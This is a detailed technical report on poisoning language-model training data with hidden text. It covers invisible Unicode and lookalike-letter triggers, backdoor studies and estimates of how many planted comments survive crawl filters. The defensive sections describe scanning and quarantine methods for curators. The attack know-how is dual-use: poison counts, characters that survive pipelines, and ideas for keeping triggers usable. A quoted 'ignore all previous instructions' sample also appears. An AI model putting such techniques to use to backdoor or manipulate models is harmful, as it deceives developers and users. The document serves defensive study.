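Graf and colleagues found that the effect of a different kind of poison weakened after fine-tuning on clean data. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company. With 0.1% poison, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After the fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

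Larger models lost more of the poison's effect in this study, but showed more of it in the agent study. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning rarely affects an association between a specific trigger and a specific command. The studies also measured the effect differently, and the best of 32 attempts can reveal a weak remaining effect that an average would hide.

A planted statement may also leave effects after the model stops repeating it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on Facebook posts that claimed there were 183 criminal charges for deliberately lighting fires, when the true number was 24. As training continued, the number of answers giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But when the researchers checked the models' answers against thresholds of 50 and 100, wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text had 68 wrong outcomes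 out of 96, so the posts explain only part of the error. Still, asking a model to repeat a planted fact is a poor way to test whether the posts still affect it.

### When the count matters and when the percentage does

A simple model helps to explain why dilution protects against some poison and not against other kinds. If N poisoned documents and C clean ones contain the same context, the poisoned share of the evidence about what follows it is

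N / (N + C)

Almost no clean document contains a good trigger, so nearly all the documents that contain it are poisoned, however large the dataset becomes. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association. False claims about a common subject are diluted by clean documents on the same subject, which become more numerous as the dataset grows. If 10,000 clean documents discuss a vaccine, 250 false ones make up 2.4% of all the documents about it. In a dataset ten times larger, they make up 0.25%.

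In the best-known study of false claims, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to the Pile, a widely used training dataset. As quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The replacement took 2,000 articles. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises the study in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

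The attack used more than twice as many tokens as the gibberish backdoor and had a much smaller measured effect. We would expect this if false claims compete with true ones, although the two measures of effect are not directly comparable. The attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject.

This study is also more relevant to hidden text than the others. NYU Langone reports that the team showed how someone could use invisible HTML to hide fake articles on a website, where a crawler might collect them. But the team measured the harm by putting misinformation directly into the dataset, and did not trace a hidden article from a web page into a trained model.

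We can roughly check the simple model against the results from Graf and colleagues, because they varied both the share of poison and the size of the dataset. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the amount of poison.

| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift in preference before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
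| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, although the poison's share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. The absolute amount seems to have mattered more than the percentage, even though the poison consisted of ordinary claims without a trigger. Perhaps few clean pages directly compare these companies, which would keep C small. However, model size changed along with the dataset, and a larger model may learn more from each example, so this evidence is only suggestive.

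Counting true and false statements is also not enough to predict what a model will learn, because some errors are easier to learn than others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a random error. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer 59% of the time, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. The paper suggests that this preference can disappear when the errors are consistent with each other, as an attacker's presumably would be.

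The percentage matters most clearly for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on much larger shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training (this C is not the count of clean documents above). Training on such a mixture minimises a weighted average of the model's errors, with weight 1 − ε on clean text and ε on poison, and the total number of documents does not appear in that average. The researchers prove that if the model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the damage would generally grow with the square of ε, so a would equal 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. To explain this, the researchers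 propose that a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples, which would break the smooth relationship.

Theory has not yet explained why the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor should be nearly constant. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study how strong a trigger must be to work at a given poisoned share in a network of a single artificial neuron. If the share is 100 times smaller, the trigger must be 10 times as strong when the network cannot learn new features from the data, but only about 3 times as strong when it can. This helps explain why tiny shares can be enough for modern networks. But the required strength still rises as the share falls, whereas in the gibberish experiment the same trigger kept working.

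In the credential-stealing experiment, the number of poisoned examples determined whether Pallakonda and colleagues could install the backdoor at all, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples determined whether it stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Backdoors that fire without the trigger are much easier to catch because the agent uploads credentials during ordinary work.

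## Does hidden text survive data cleaning, and do models learn from it?

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker who hides text on a web page first has to get it through text extraction, cleaning and tokenization. Invisible characters usually survive all three, and models can learn long sequences of them in fine-tuning. However, a brief search found no experiment in which invisible text implanted a harmful behaviour during pretraining.

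### What text extractors keep

HTML comments usually do not survive data cleaning. The open datasets Dolma 3 and DCLM use the Resiliparse extractor, which leaves out comments, scripts and style elements, according to its documentation, *HTML2Text*. By default, it also leaves out form fields and the text descriptions of images. Text in HTML comments, the main hiding place on GitHub, is therefore unlikely to reach a dataset of web pages. It could still reach a dataset if a curator collects README files or issue text directly from GitHub, because that text needs no HTML extractor.

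Another extractor, Trafilatura, includes "comments" by default, but these are the ones readers post under an article. Li, Gardner and colleagues explain that Trafilatura targets varied material such as lists, tables and comments, while jusText targets full English sentences. Trafilatura is therefore probably more likely than jusText to keep a short comment or a string of symbols.

We know less about what happens to text hidden by a style rule. Resiliparse is meant to extract a page's visible text, but the parts it is described as skipping are scripts, style elements and a few other "(generally) invisible elements", which are invisible because of their tags. To recognise an ordinary paragraph as hidden, a tool has to check its styling, and we know of no test of whether the main extractors do this. At least some conversion tools keep such text, since the models that Khodayari and colleagues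 tested sometimes followed hidden instructions after the pages were converted to plain text.

The small programming library decruft removes elements whose own markup turns off their display, makes them fully transparent or labels them as hidden. Rules like these can miss elements hidden by a style defined in a separate file. We know of no pretraining dataset whose curators use decruft.

Text also has to be in the page before any scripts run, because Common Crawl stores the HTML as the server sends it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl to see whether attackers could use automated advertising to place text in training data. They found no text advertisements, because scripts fill the slots only when a browser loads the page. If a script instead deletes a paragraph as the page loads, the crawler should still store the paragraph even though visitors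 never see it, but the researchers did not test this.

### Invisible characters from web page to token

Li, Eichler and colleagues mark documents with invisible characters to detect whether the documents are used in fine-tuning. They tested whether their 130 characters survive each step before the text reaches a model.

| Step | What the researchers tested | Characters that survived, out of 130 |
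|---|---|---|
| Copying from a web page | LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub | 130 on each |
| PDF | Text extraction with a common Python library | 20 with one font, 2 with another |
| Cleaning | Reconstructions of the C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb pipelines | 130 in each |
| Cleaning | A reconstruction of the Pile's pipeline | 123 |
| Tokenization | Nine tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 130 in each |
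| Tokenization | The tokenizer of T5-small, an older Google model | 124 |

Reddit replaced all 130 characters with visible codes in the page source, and LinkedIn replaced 105. The information was still recoverable, but if an extractor does not convert the codes back, they appear in the dataset as ordinary text that a reviewer can see.

The Pile's pipeline removed seven characters, the zero-width no-break space and six formatting controls (U+206A to U+206F), so it kept the zero-width space and the joiners. Tag characters belong to one of the two Unicode categories that the researchers searched but are not among the seven removed, so the museum page's invisible "six" would probably survive too.

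The researchers tested the cleaning pipelines on a single sentence with invisible characters inserted. They reused the official code where they could and wrote the missing parts from published descriptions. The results are good evidence that public pipelines do not routinely strip these characters, but commercial developers do not publish their pipelines and may clean text more thoroughly.

In most of the tokenizers, a typical invisible character became three or four tokens, as we would expect if the tokenizer splits it into bytes. In the two T5 tokenizers, 124 of the characters added exactly one token each. This may be an "unknown" token that stands for any character missing from the vocabulary. If so, the model's input would show that a character was there but not which one.

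### Filters that remove the whole page

Cleaning can also remove hidden text by discarding the whole document. Li, Eichler and colleagues note that some pipelines may give text with invisible characters a lower quality score, which could exclude the document. They did not measure how often this happens.

Graf and colleagues measured how often data cleaning removes visible comments. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that an attacker can post on a page, that the comment survives extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

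To test whether hidden text survives data cleaning, researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the stored pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, so they didn't have to post anything on real websites. The text extractor Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the replacements.

The pages then went through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8%, the language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through about 5.5%. The chance that a comment reaches the dataset is therefore

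0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 comments in the dataset, the number of documents that was enough in the gibberish experiment, would need to try about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would need far fewer posts than this suggests. If we count only pages with comments, the attacker needs 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 posts, which software could make automatically.

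However, the estimate assumes that an attacker can post wherever comments appear. The same researchers separately counted comment forms and found that only about 23% of pages with comments had one that required no account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number to try would rise to more than 800,000. Protection against automated posting would raise it further.

The filters evaluate the page as a whole, so the wording of a comment made little difference. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

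It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough to implant a backdoor. They would contain about 9,400 words in total, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained 420,000 tokens.

### What the planted comments did to models

In their pretraining experiments with rival companies, Graf and colleagues mixed the planted text directly into the training data at fixed rates. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, and used 40 for training and 20 for testing. They tested each model by comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped.

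Fine-tuning on clean example conversations (instruction tuning) removed most of the resulting preference in the larger models. The largest model still showed a small shift of 2.3 percentage points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 points with 0.01% and 2.6 points with 0.1%. This shift may not be a real effect, because if the poison caused it, we would expect a hundredfold increase in poison to make more difference.

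The format of the planted text mattered little before instruction tuning. In the largest model, the shift was 18 to 19 points whether the text looked like a chatbot conversation, had "Q" and "A" labels, or had no labels. After tuning, the version without labels, which would be the hardest for a filter to recognise, had no measurable effect.

### Rewriting the data

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters following a trigger survived in 1.2%. When the poison was a question containing a trigger, followed by a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70.0% of documents and the trigger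 in 6.7%.

The invisible marks were even more fragile. Li, Eichler and colleagues found that none survived paraphrasing, or translation into French or Russian and back. Nearly all survived when typing errors were added, words were replaced with synonyms or words were swapped, because these changes leave the invisible characters in place. Rewriting therefore protects well against invisible characters, but much less well against fluent false claims. Running a model over the entire dataset to rewrite it also takes a lot of computing power.

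### Teaching a model an invisible mark

Li, Eichler and colleagues designed each mark as a cue and a reply, to test whether a model had learned it. A model trained on the marked documents should produce the reply when given the cue.

The researchers started with 130 invisible characters and dropped nine that can affect text direction, leaving 121 for the marks. Single characters were hard to detect in early tests, so the researchers grouped them into "syllables" of four. A cue has five syllables and a reply has three. The software divides each document into passages. It inserts the first four syllables of the cue into one passage, and the last syllable of the cue, followed by the reply, into the next. It repeats these syllables throughout, at roughly one every eight words.

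To test a model, an auditor gives it the passage that contains most of the cue, followed by the start of the next passage, stopping before the first syllable of the reply. The model continues the text, and the auditor's software deletes everything visible from the output and searches the rest for the 12-character reply. There are about 10^25 possible replies of that length, so a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

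A ranking test provides a further safeguard. The owner of the documents receives a set of K possible marks, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the others secret. The auditor then tests the model with all of them and ranks them by the number of correct replies. If the model never trained on the documents, the published mark has no advantage over the others. The false positive rate is then at most

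k / K

where k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. With 100 marks, of which only the top one counts, the rate is at most 1%.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on blog posts, poems and news articles. Each dataset had 1,000 documents. The table shows how often the models produced the correct reply to a single prompt.

| Documents | Model | 40 marked documents | 50 marked documents |
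|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 43.1% |
| Blog posts | LLaMA-2-7B | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Poems | Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Poems | LLaMA-2-7B | 75.3% | 81.5% |
| News | Mistral-7B | 29.8% | 77.2% |
| News | LLaMA-2-7B | 81.5% | 89.8% |

The models almost never gave the reply when there were too few marked documents. Mistral's rate on blog posts was 6.0% with 30 documents. The rate rose quickly above a threshold that depended on the model and the type of text, and then levelled off.

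The full test detected the mark in 29 of the 30 combinations of mark, model and dataset (96.7%). In the one failure, Mistral never repeated a mark in the news articles. In more than 100,000 prompts with unused marks, no model produced the corresponding reply.

Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the marks, even when the marked share fell to 0.25%. This resembles the poisoning results in which the number of documents mattered more than their share. However, the rates varied a lot. Mistral's rate on news was 74% with 3,000 total documents and about 25% with 1,000 or 9,000.

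The models generally repeated the marks more reliably when the data contained up to 50 different ones, each in its own documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed the same trend. Exposure to many marks may help a model learn to continue invisible sequences in general.

This is strong evidence that models can learn long invisible sequences exactly. But the conditions favoured learning, because the researchers trained the models on every document three times and each document repeated its mark many times. The researchers also trained small adapters rather than the whole model. They make no claim about pretraining, which they say may weaken the signal.

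### Invisible and lookalike triggers in earlier models

Several years earlier, researchers had used invisible characters as backdoor triggers in models that classify or translate text. *BadNL* (2020) added zero-width characters to a word in a review and labelled the review with the attacker's chosen sentiment. With the trigger at the end of the text, the attack succeeded in 99.3 to 100% of cases on three datasets. Those tests poisoned half of the training data, but on one dataset, poisoned copies of 3% of the reviews were enough for a success rate above 90%.

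Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, used lookalike letters instead. They fine-tuned a classifier to label abusive comments as harmless when lookalikes replaced the first three characters. With only 87 poisoned comments, 0.3% of the training data, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time.

The same researchers made a translation model insert a false sentence about an election when the input contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.05% of the data was enough for a success rate near 100%, though that was about 20,000 of the 40.8 million sentence pairs. Moving the three lookalikes from the start of the sentence to the end reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 5.7%.

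Both attacks relied on tokenizers that replaced a word containing an unfamiliar character with a general "unknown" token, which the model learned to associate with the attacker's chosen output. Most current tokenizers split an unfamiliar character into bytes instead, so these success rates do not carry over directly. The change might even help an attacker, because a particular sequence of bytes is a more specific trigger than a token shared by every unknown character.

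A backdoor can also produce invisible characters. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an attack on software that reads text from images. A small pattern in the image makes the software add invisible characters to an otherwise correct transcription. A curator who builds a dataset from scanned pages could therefore introduce hidden text that was not in the originals.

### Lookalike letters in pretraining

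Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) ran the closest test of pretraining in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They marked 256 documents with lookalike letters and trained small models from scratch on text from the Pile. For each word, they chose at random which letters to replace and used the same spelling throughout the marked documents. A lookalike can split a common word into several rare tokens. For example, the GPT-2 tokenizer represents "have" as one token, but as four when lookalikes replace the "a" and "e".

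The researchers then compared the model's loss on the marked text with its loss on versions that used other random spellings. Loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens, which also determines perplexity. A model not trained on the marked text should predict all versions about equally well. The trained models predicted the version they were trained on better, so they had learned from differences that a reader could not see.

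Adding clean data made the marks harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters, but they remained strong in one with 410 million. The largest of these datasets had 12 billion tokens, far fewer than current models are trained on. To study a larger model, the researchers had to rely on visible text. They found that BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained mainly on 341 billion tokens, had reliably memorised random-looking codes that occurred at least 90 times.

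Lookalike marks can interfere with each other, because each word has only a few possible spellings and most of them end up in the data. When Li, Eichler and colleagues put 50 such marks into a fine-tuning dataset, this test could no longer detect them reliably. Invisible sequences did not have this problem.

### From a memorised mark to a backdoor

A cue that produces a reply resembles a trigger that produces a behaviour, but an attacker would need a trigger that works in many contexts and a behaviour that does some damage. In the experiment by Li, Eichler and colleagues, the reply is a harmless string of invisible characters. The prompts contained the document's original words as well as the cue, so we cannot tell whether the cue alone would work in a new text.

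HalfLife shows that planted comments could plausibly reach pretraining data, but it does not fill this gap because the comments were visible, the posting was simulated and the models learned preferences without a trigger. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, 85% ran on WordPress, which was not among the four websites where Li, Eichler and colleagues tested invisible characters. We therefore cannot estimate the chance of an invisible backdoor by combining the inclusion rate from one study with the reply rate from the other.

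An invisible trigger would also have to reach the model after training. When Li, Eichler and colleagues pasted the 130 characters into public chatbots and asked for them back, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all of them, but ChatGPT returned only 32. A company that filters its users' input could block many invisible triggers even if it didn't know its model had a backdoor.

An attacker could avoid that filter by hiding the training passage and keeping the trigger visible. For example, a style rule could hide a paragraph of ordinary letters that teaches a model to respond to a rare but normal word. Users could then type that word without any unusual characters.

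## How can a curator detect hidden text?

A curator can find hidden text by comparing what a model would receive with what a person would see. This works whatever the text says. For invisible characters, a program can look up each code point in Unicode's tables, which is fast enough to do for a whole dataset. For text hidden by styling, a program has to render the page as an image and read the words from it, which is far slower, so the curator has to choose which pages to check.

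### Scanning the characters

A character scan has five steps:

1. Read the code points of the extracted text before normalising it.
2. Flag every character that might be invisible.
3. Clear the ones that the writing system or an emoji needs in that position.
4. Decode what remains.
5. Strip the characters, drop the document or set it aside, and log the decision.

A curator should scan the text after extracting it. Some websites, such as Reddit, store invisible characters as visible codes. A scan of the page source would miss these codes, and an extractor may then turn them back into invisible characters.

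The scan should come before normalisation, which rewrites some characters in a standard form and can erase signs of tampering. It should also come before duplicates are removed, because a byte-for-byte comparison treats two identical-looking copies of a page as separate documents if their invisible characters differ.

A program can flag code points by the general category that Unicode assigns to each one. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner called InvisibleText that flags format characters, private-use characters and unassigned code points. The format category includes tag characters, direction controls and the common zero-width characters.

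These three categories leave out variation selectors, which Unicode groups with accents and other marks that attach to the previous character. This is a serious gap because a sequence of variation selectors can encode any file. The default-ignorable class includes them, and the Unicode Consortium publishes the full list of characters in that class in DerivedCoreProperties.txt.

The scanner's tables have to be up to date. In *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the Unicode Consortium announced 13,047 new characters for the version planned for September 2026. ICU, a library many companies use to handle international text, adopted that version on October 27. A scanner with older tables would flag every new character as unassigned, including the letters of newly added scripts.

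Unusual spaces need a separate check because they are neither default ignorable nor in any of the three categories. A writer can hide a message by choosing between spaces that look alike. But an unusual space is weak evidence of an attack. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, report that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took them for a secret watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Such answers may since have spread across the web and into crawls.

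### Letting necessary characters through

Deleting every flagged character would damage ordinary text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of the Persian word for "a letter", which becomes the word for "names" without the non-joiner. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner. Deleting joiners would also split a family emoji into separate people, and deleting tag characters would turn the emoji for Scotland's flag into a plain black flag.

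A better rule is to allow an invisible character only where it changes what a person sees. For the two joiners, the Consortium defines three such contexts:

- A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- A non-joiner may stand between two letters if a virama comes before it. A virama is a sign in many South Asian scripts that removes a consonant's vowel, which often makes the consonant merge with the next one.
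- A joiner may follow a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next.

A program can test each context with a short search pattern. The pattern for the first is

`LJ T* ZWNJ T* RJ`

LJ is a letter that can connect to the next one, RJ is a letter that can connect to the previous one, ZWNJ is the non-joiner, and T* is any number of marks that do not interrupt the connection. The Consortium notes that joiners are rare enough for these tests to add no significant computation.

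The Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers such as domain names, so a curator should try them on ordinary text in each language before relying on them. A writer could also hide a message in Tamil text that passes the test, because Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, but the rules allow joiners in other positions, and in most of those they make no visible difference. The Consortium suggests stricter rules for scripts like Tamil.

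Variation selectors are easier to check. The Unicode Consortium's *StandardizedVariants.txt* explains that only three kinds of sequence may contain them: standardised sequences, registered variants of Chinese characters, and emoji. Anywhere else, a selector has no visible effect. A scanner can therefore accept a selector that forms a listed pair with the character before it, and flag all others. If several selectors follow one emoji, the scanner can accept at most the first.

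Only three flag emoji currently use tag characters, so a scanner can also check these characters against a list. It can compare each full sequence, from the opening black flag to the closing tag, with those three emoji. Unicode publishes a similar list of emoji that contain joiners.

Direction controls are harder to screen because Arabic and Hebrew documents use them legitimately. For the display names in email addresses, the Unicode Consortium permits three simple direction marks but not the controls that affect a longer stretch of text. A curator could let the same three marks through and test the other controls by comparing the display order with and without them. It's hard to think of an innocent reason for a control to reverse the letters within a word.

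### Decoding what remains

A reviewer can decode the remaining characters to reveal any message they contain. For tag characters, a program subtracts hexadecimal E0000 from each code point to recover the ordinary letter. For a long run of two zero-width characters, it can treat one as 0 and the other as 1, then swap them, and check whether either version produces readable text when the digits are grouped in eights. It can convert variation selectors to bytes in a similar way.

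Language models are a poor substitute for these rules. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested six models on ten ways of hiding a watermark in text, and none recovered the watermark, even when given the method. Models that could run code did much better in Graves's tests, but a curator can run the same code without a model.

The AI classifier that Nakibly and Babo used could not judge encoded text either. Several of the messages they decoded in popular READMEs were copies of one well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Programs that build lists of recommended projects had copied it from repository descriptions. So even a hidden message that is readable once decoded may have reached a page without the page owner's knowledge.

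A sequence can be harmful even if it decodes to nothing. Li, Eichler and colleagues taught models invisible marks that were random and had no meaning, and a backdoor trigger does not need a meaning either. The scanner should therefore keep a long sequence flagged even if every decoder fails.

### Why normalisation is not enough

Unicode can store the same visible text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by an accent. Normalisation converts these alternatives to a single form, and a curator might expect it to remove hidden characters too.

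Unicode normalization does not remove most hidden text. The common form NFC, which combines letters with their accents, removes almost none of the hidden data that Nemecek and colleagues studied. The stronger form NFKC also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, such as full-width letters and most non-standard spaces. But it leaves zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors in place, and it does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one.

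NFKC also removes distinctions that a model should learn. According to the Unicode Consortium, it splits the "fi" ligature into two letters, which is harmless, but it removes superscript formatting, which turns 2⁵ into 25.

### Lookalike letters

Braun and colleagues showed how a scanner for invisible characters can miss a working trigger. They fine-tuned models that generate both text and images on 10,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. The trigger was a prompt in which the Greek omicron (U+03BF) replaced the Latin "o". Depending on the model and the target, the trigger made the models add a chosen logo or symbol to 40 to 80% of images.

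The researchers then ran InvisibleText on 100 prompts that contained the trigger. It flagged none of them, because the omicron is an ordinary visible letter. A gibberish detector flagged 70 of these prompts and none of the 100 clean ones, apparently because the substitutions made the text seem slightly nonsensical.

A curator can look for this kind of substitution with Unicode's confusables data, a list of characters that resemble each other. According to paultendo, in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, the list covers 6,565 characters. The Unicode Consortium uses it to calculate a "skeleton" for a piece of text, in four main steps:

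1. Split accented letters into a base letter and separate accents.
2. Remove default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with the standard representative of everything that looks like it.
4. Split any accented letters that the replacement produced.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For example, "paypal" in Latin letters and "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters produce the same skeleton. The full method first puts the characters in their display order, so it can also handle direction controls.

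The skeleton is useful for comparison but not as training text. It replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase "l", which would corrupt any date or price containing a 1. Nemecek and colleagues removed the hidden data in all 40 language varieties they tested by combining the full skeleton with NFKC-style folding and a single form for all spaces. Such thorough cleaning is suitable for a temporary copy that a scanner checks and then discards.

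A scanner has to apply the same steps in the same order to the suspect word and to the words it is compared with, because the order can change the result. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo explains that NFKC turns a mathematical bold "I" into an ordinary capital "I", while the confusables data treats it as a lowercase "l" because the two look alike.

Searching only for confusable words would produce far too many false alarms. The Unicode Consortium warns that the test for lookalikes from other scripts flags many legitimate strings, because many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. A scanner can first look for words that mix scripts, then check whether their skeleton, the form in which lookalike characters are replaced by a standard one, matches a common word in the document's language. The second check excludes words such as "Β-carotene" with a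 Greek beta, which mixes scripts but does not imitate a word in Latin letters.

A word written entirely in another script passes a test for words that mix scripts. For example, "scope" can be written with five Cyrillic letters and look the same. To find it, a scanner would have to flag a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence and compare its skeleton (the word with each character replaced by a standard lookalike) with those of English words.

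There are gaps in the data as well. The confusables list has few entries for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts, so a scanner that relies on it is weaker in those languages. In English, the problem is that there are so many kinds of substitute. Nemecek and colleagues measured how much hidden data a text could carry. A character with k interchangeable forms can carry

log₂ k bits

Substituting characters could hide an average of 4.78 bits per character in English text. Latin-script languages kept 93 to 95% of their capacity without lookalikes from other scripts, because most of it came from full-width, mathematical and similar versions of letters. A check for mixed scripts would miss these versions, though a reader would notice many of them. A curator can find them by comparing the text before and after NFKC normalization.

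### One line through the rules

Suppose the museum's page now shows "The museum opens at ten", a red heart, and the Persian word for "a letter", which is the name of a new exhibition. The line contains five characters or sequences that a scan should check.

| In the file | Flag by character type | Check in context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek omicron (U+03BF) at the start of "opens" | None, because it is a visible letter | The word mixes scripts and has the same skeleton as "opens" | Suspicious |
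| Tag letters U+E0073, U+E0069 and U+E0078 after "ten" | Format, default ignorable | No flag emoji comes before them | Suspicious, decodes to "six" |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) before the heart | Format, default ignorable | It has no purpose next to an ordinary space | Unnecessary |
| Variation selector (U+FE0F) after the heart | Default ignorable | The pair is on the emoji list | Keep |
| Non-joiner (U+200C) in the Persian word | Format, default ignorable | The letters on either side would otherwise connect | Keep |

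Normalising the line to NFKC would change none of these characters. Deleting all the invisible ones would remove "six", but it would also remove the necessary non-joiner, which would rename the exhibition "names", and the omicron would remain. InvisibleText, using its three categories, would flag the non-joiner along with the tag letters and miss the omicron.

If the zero-width space were the only problem, the curator could delete it and keep the page. But the same line also contains a decoded word and a disguised letter, so it would be better to set the page aside until someone has looked at it.

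### Strip, drop or set aside

Stripping means deleting the suspicious characters and keeping the rest of the document. It suits isolated characters that probably have an innocent origin, such as a zero-width space left over from copying and pasting, or a private-use character that displayed an icon on the original site. Most hidden characters found so far have been harmless, so stripping can handle most cases without losing useful text.

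Stripping hidden text from a poisoned document may not remove all of the poisoned content. If an invisible trigger precedes a false statement, deleting the trigger breaks the link between them, but the model still trains on the statement. The deletion also removes the sign that someone tampered with the document.

Dropping the whole document avoids this problem but loses more text. If the allowlist is poor, the losses will fall mainly on languages such as Persian and Sinhala, which may already have little text in the dataset. Dropping whole documents also allows sabotage, because anyone who can post a comment on a page could add a hidden message and cause an automatic rule to remove the entire page.

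Quarantining a document keeps it out of training until a person has reviewed it. This suits long sequences, readable hidden messages and sequences that recur across unrelated websites. It requires staff, so the flags have to be few enough for them to handle.

A language model can help to sort the review queue, but its judgement of intent is not reliable enough to decide what happens to a document. Nakibly and Babo reviewed by hand 1,019 items that their classifier had labelled as attacks, and only 32 were. The classifier had put the other 11 attacks they found in a different category. A classifier also has to read text that an attacker may have written to manipulate it. Nakibly and Babo therefore marked where the hidden text began and ended, removed any imitation of those markers, and told the model never to follow instructions in the text.

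The curator should log every decision. A useful entry would contain the document's address, a hash of the text before and after cleaning, the code points and their positions, the rule that flagged them, the version of the Unicode tables, and the action taken. The curator can then search the log for patterns across the dataset. Four odd characters that mean little on one page could be a trigger if the same four appear on 250 unrelated pages.

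Repeated text can also have an innocent cause, such as a template that many people use. Nakibly and Babo did not discard repeated text automatically, because an organised attack would also repeat its text. They compared the text with earlier versions of each project's templates to find out where it came from.

Screening can also work against document owners, because a scanner that strips invisible characters deletes ownership marks like those of Li, Eichler and colleagues, whether or not the developer intends it. If the log records the deleted sequences, it could at least show that the marked document was in the dataset.

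### Comparing the page with its picture

Text extraction removes styling, so a curator who wants to find text hidden by a page's design has to work with the original HTML or PDF. Murray's PhantomLint does this by rendering the document and using optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image. It processes each block of text, such as a paragraph, as follows:

1. Search the block for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI system.
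2. If there are any, find the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
3. Render that area as an image.
4. Read the image with OCR.
5. Subtract the words that OCR found from the words in the file, and report any suspicious phrase that overlaps with the remainder.

In set notation, the tool reports

S ∩ (T − V)

where S is the suspicious phrases, T is the text in the file and V is the text that OCR can read. The area has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere. If a page quotes "ignore all previous instructions" in one paragraph and hides it in another, OCR of the whole page would find the words and the hidden copy would seem visible.

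This method does not depend on how the text is hidden. White letters, a font that displays blanks and a paragraph behind an image all leave words in the file that OCR cannot find. Text positioned outside the page produces an image of zero size, which contains no words. However, OCR can sometimes read text that a person cannot see. The software could read nearly white letters on a white background, so Murray added a step that blurs areas of low contrast before running OCR.

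Murray evaluated the tool on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents with prompts hidden in known ways | 26 | Found the prompt in all 26 |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | Found at least part of the prompt in all 113 |
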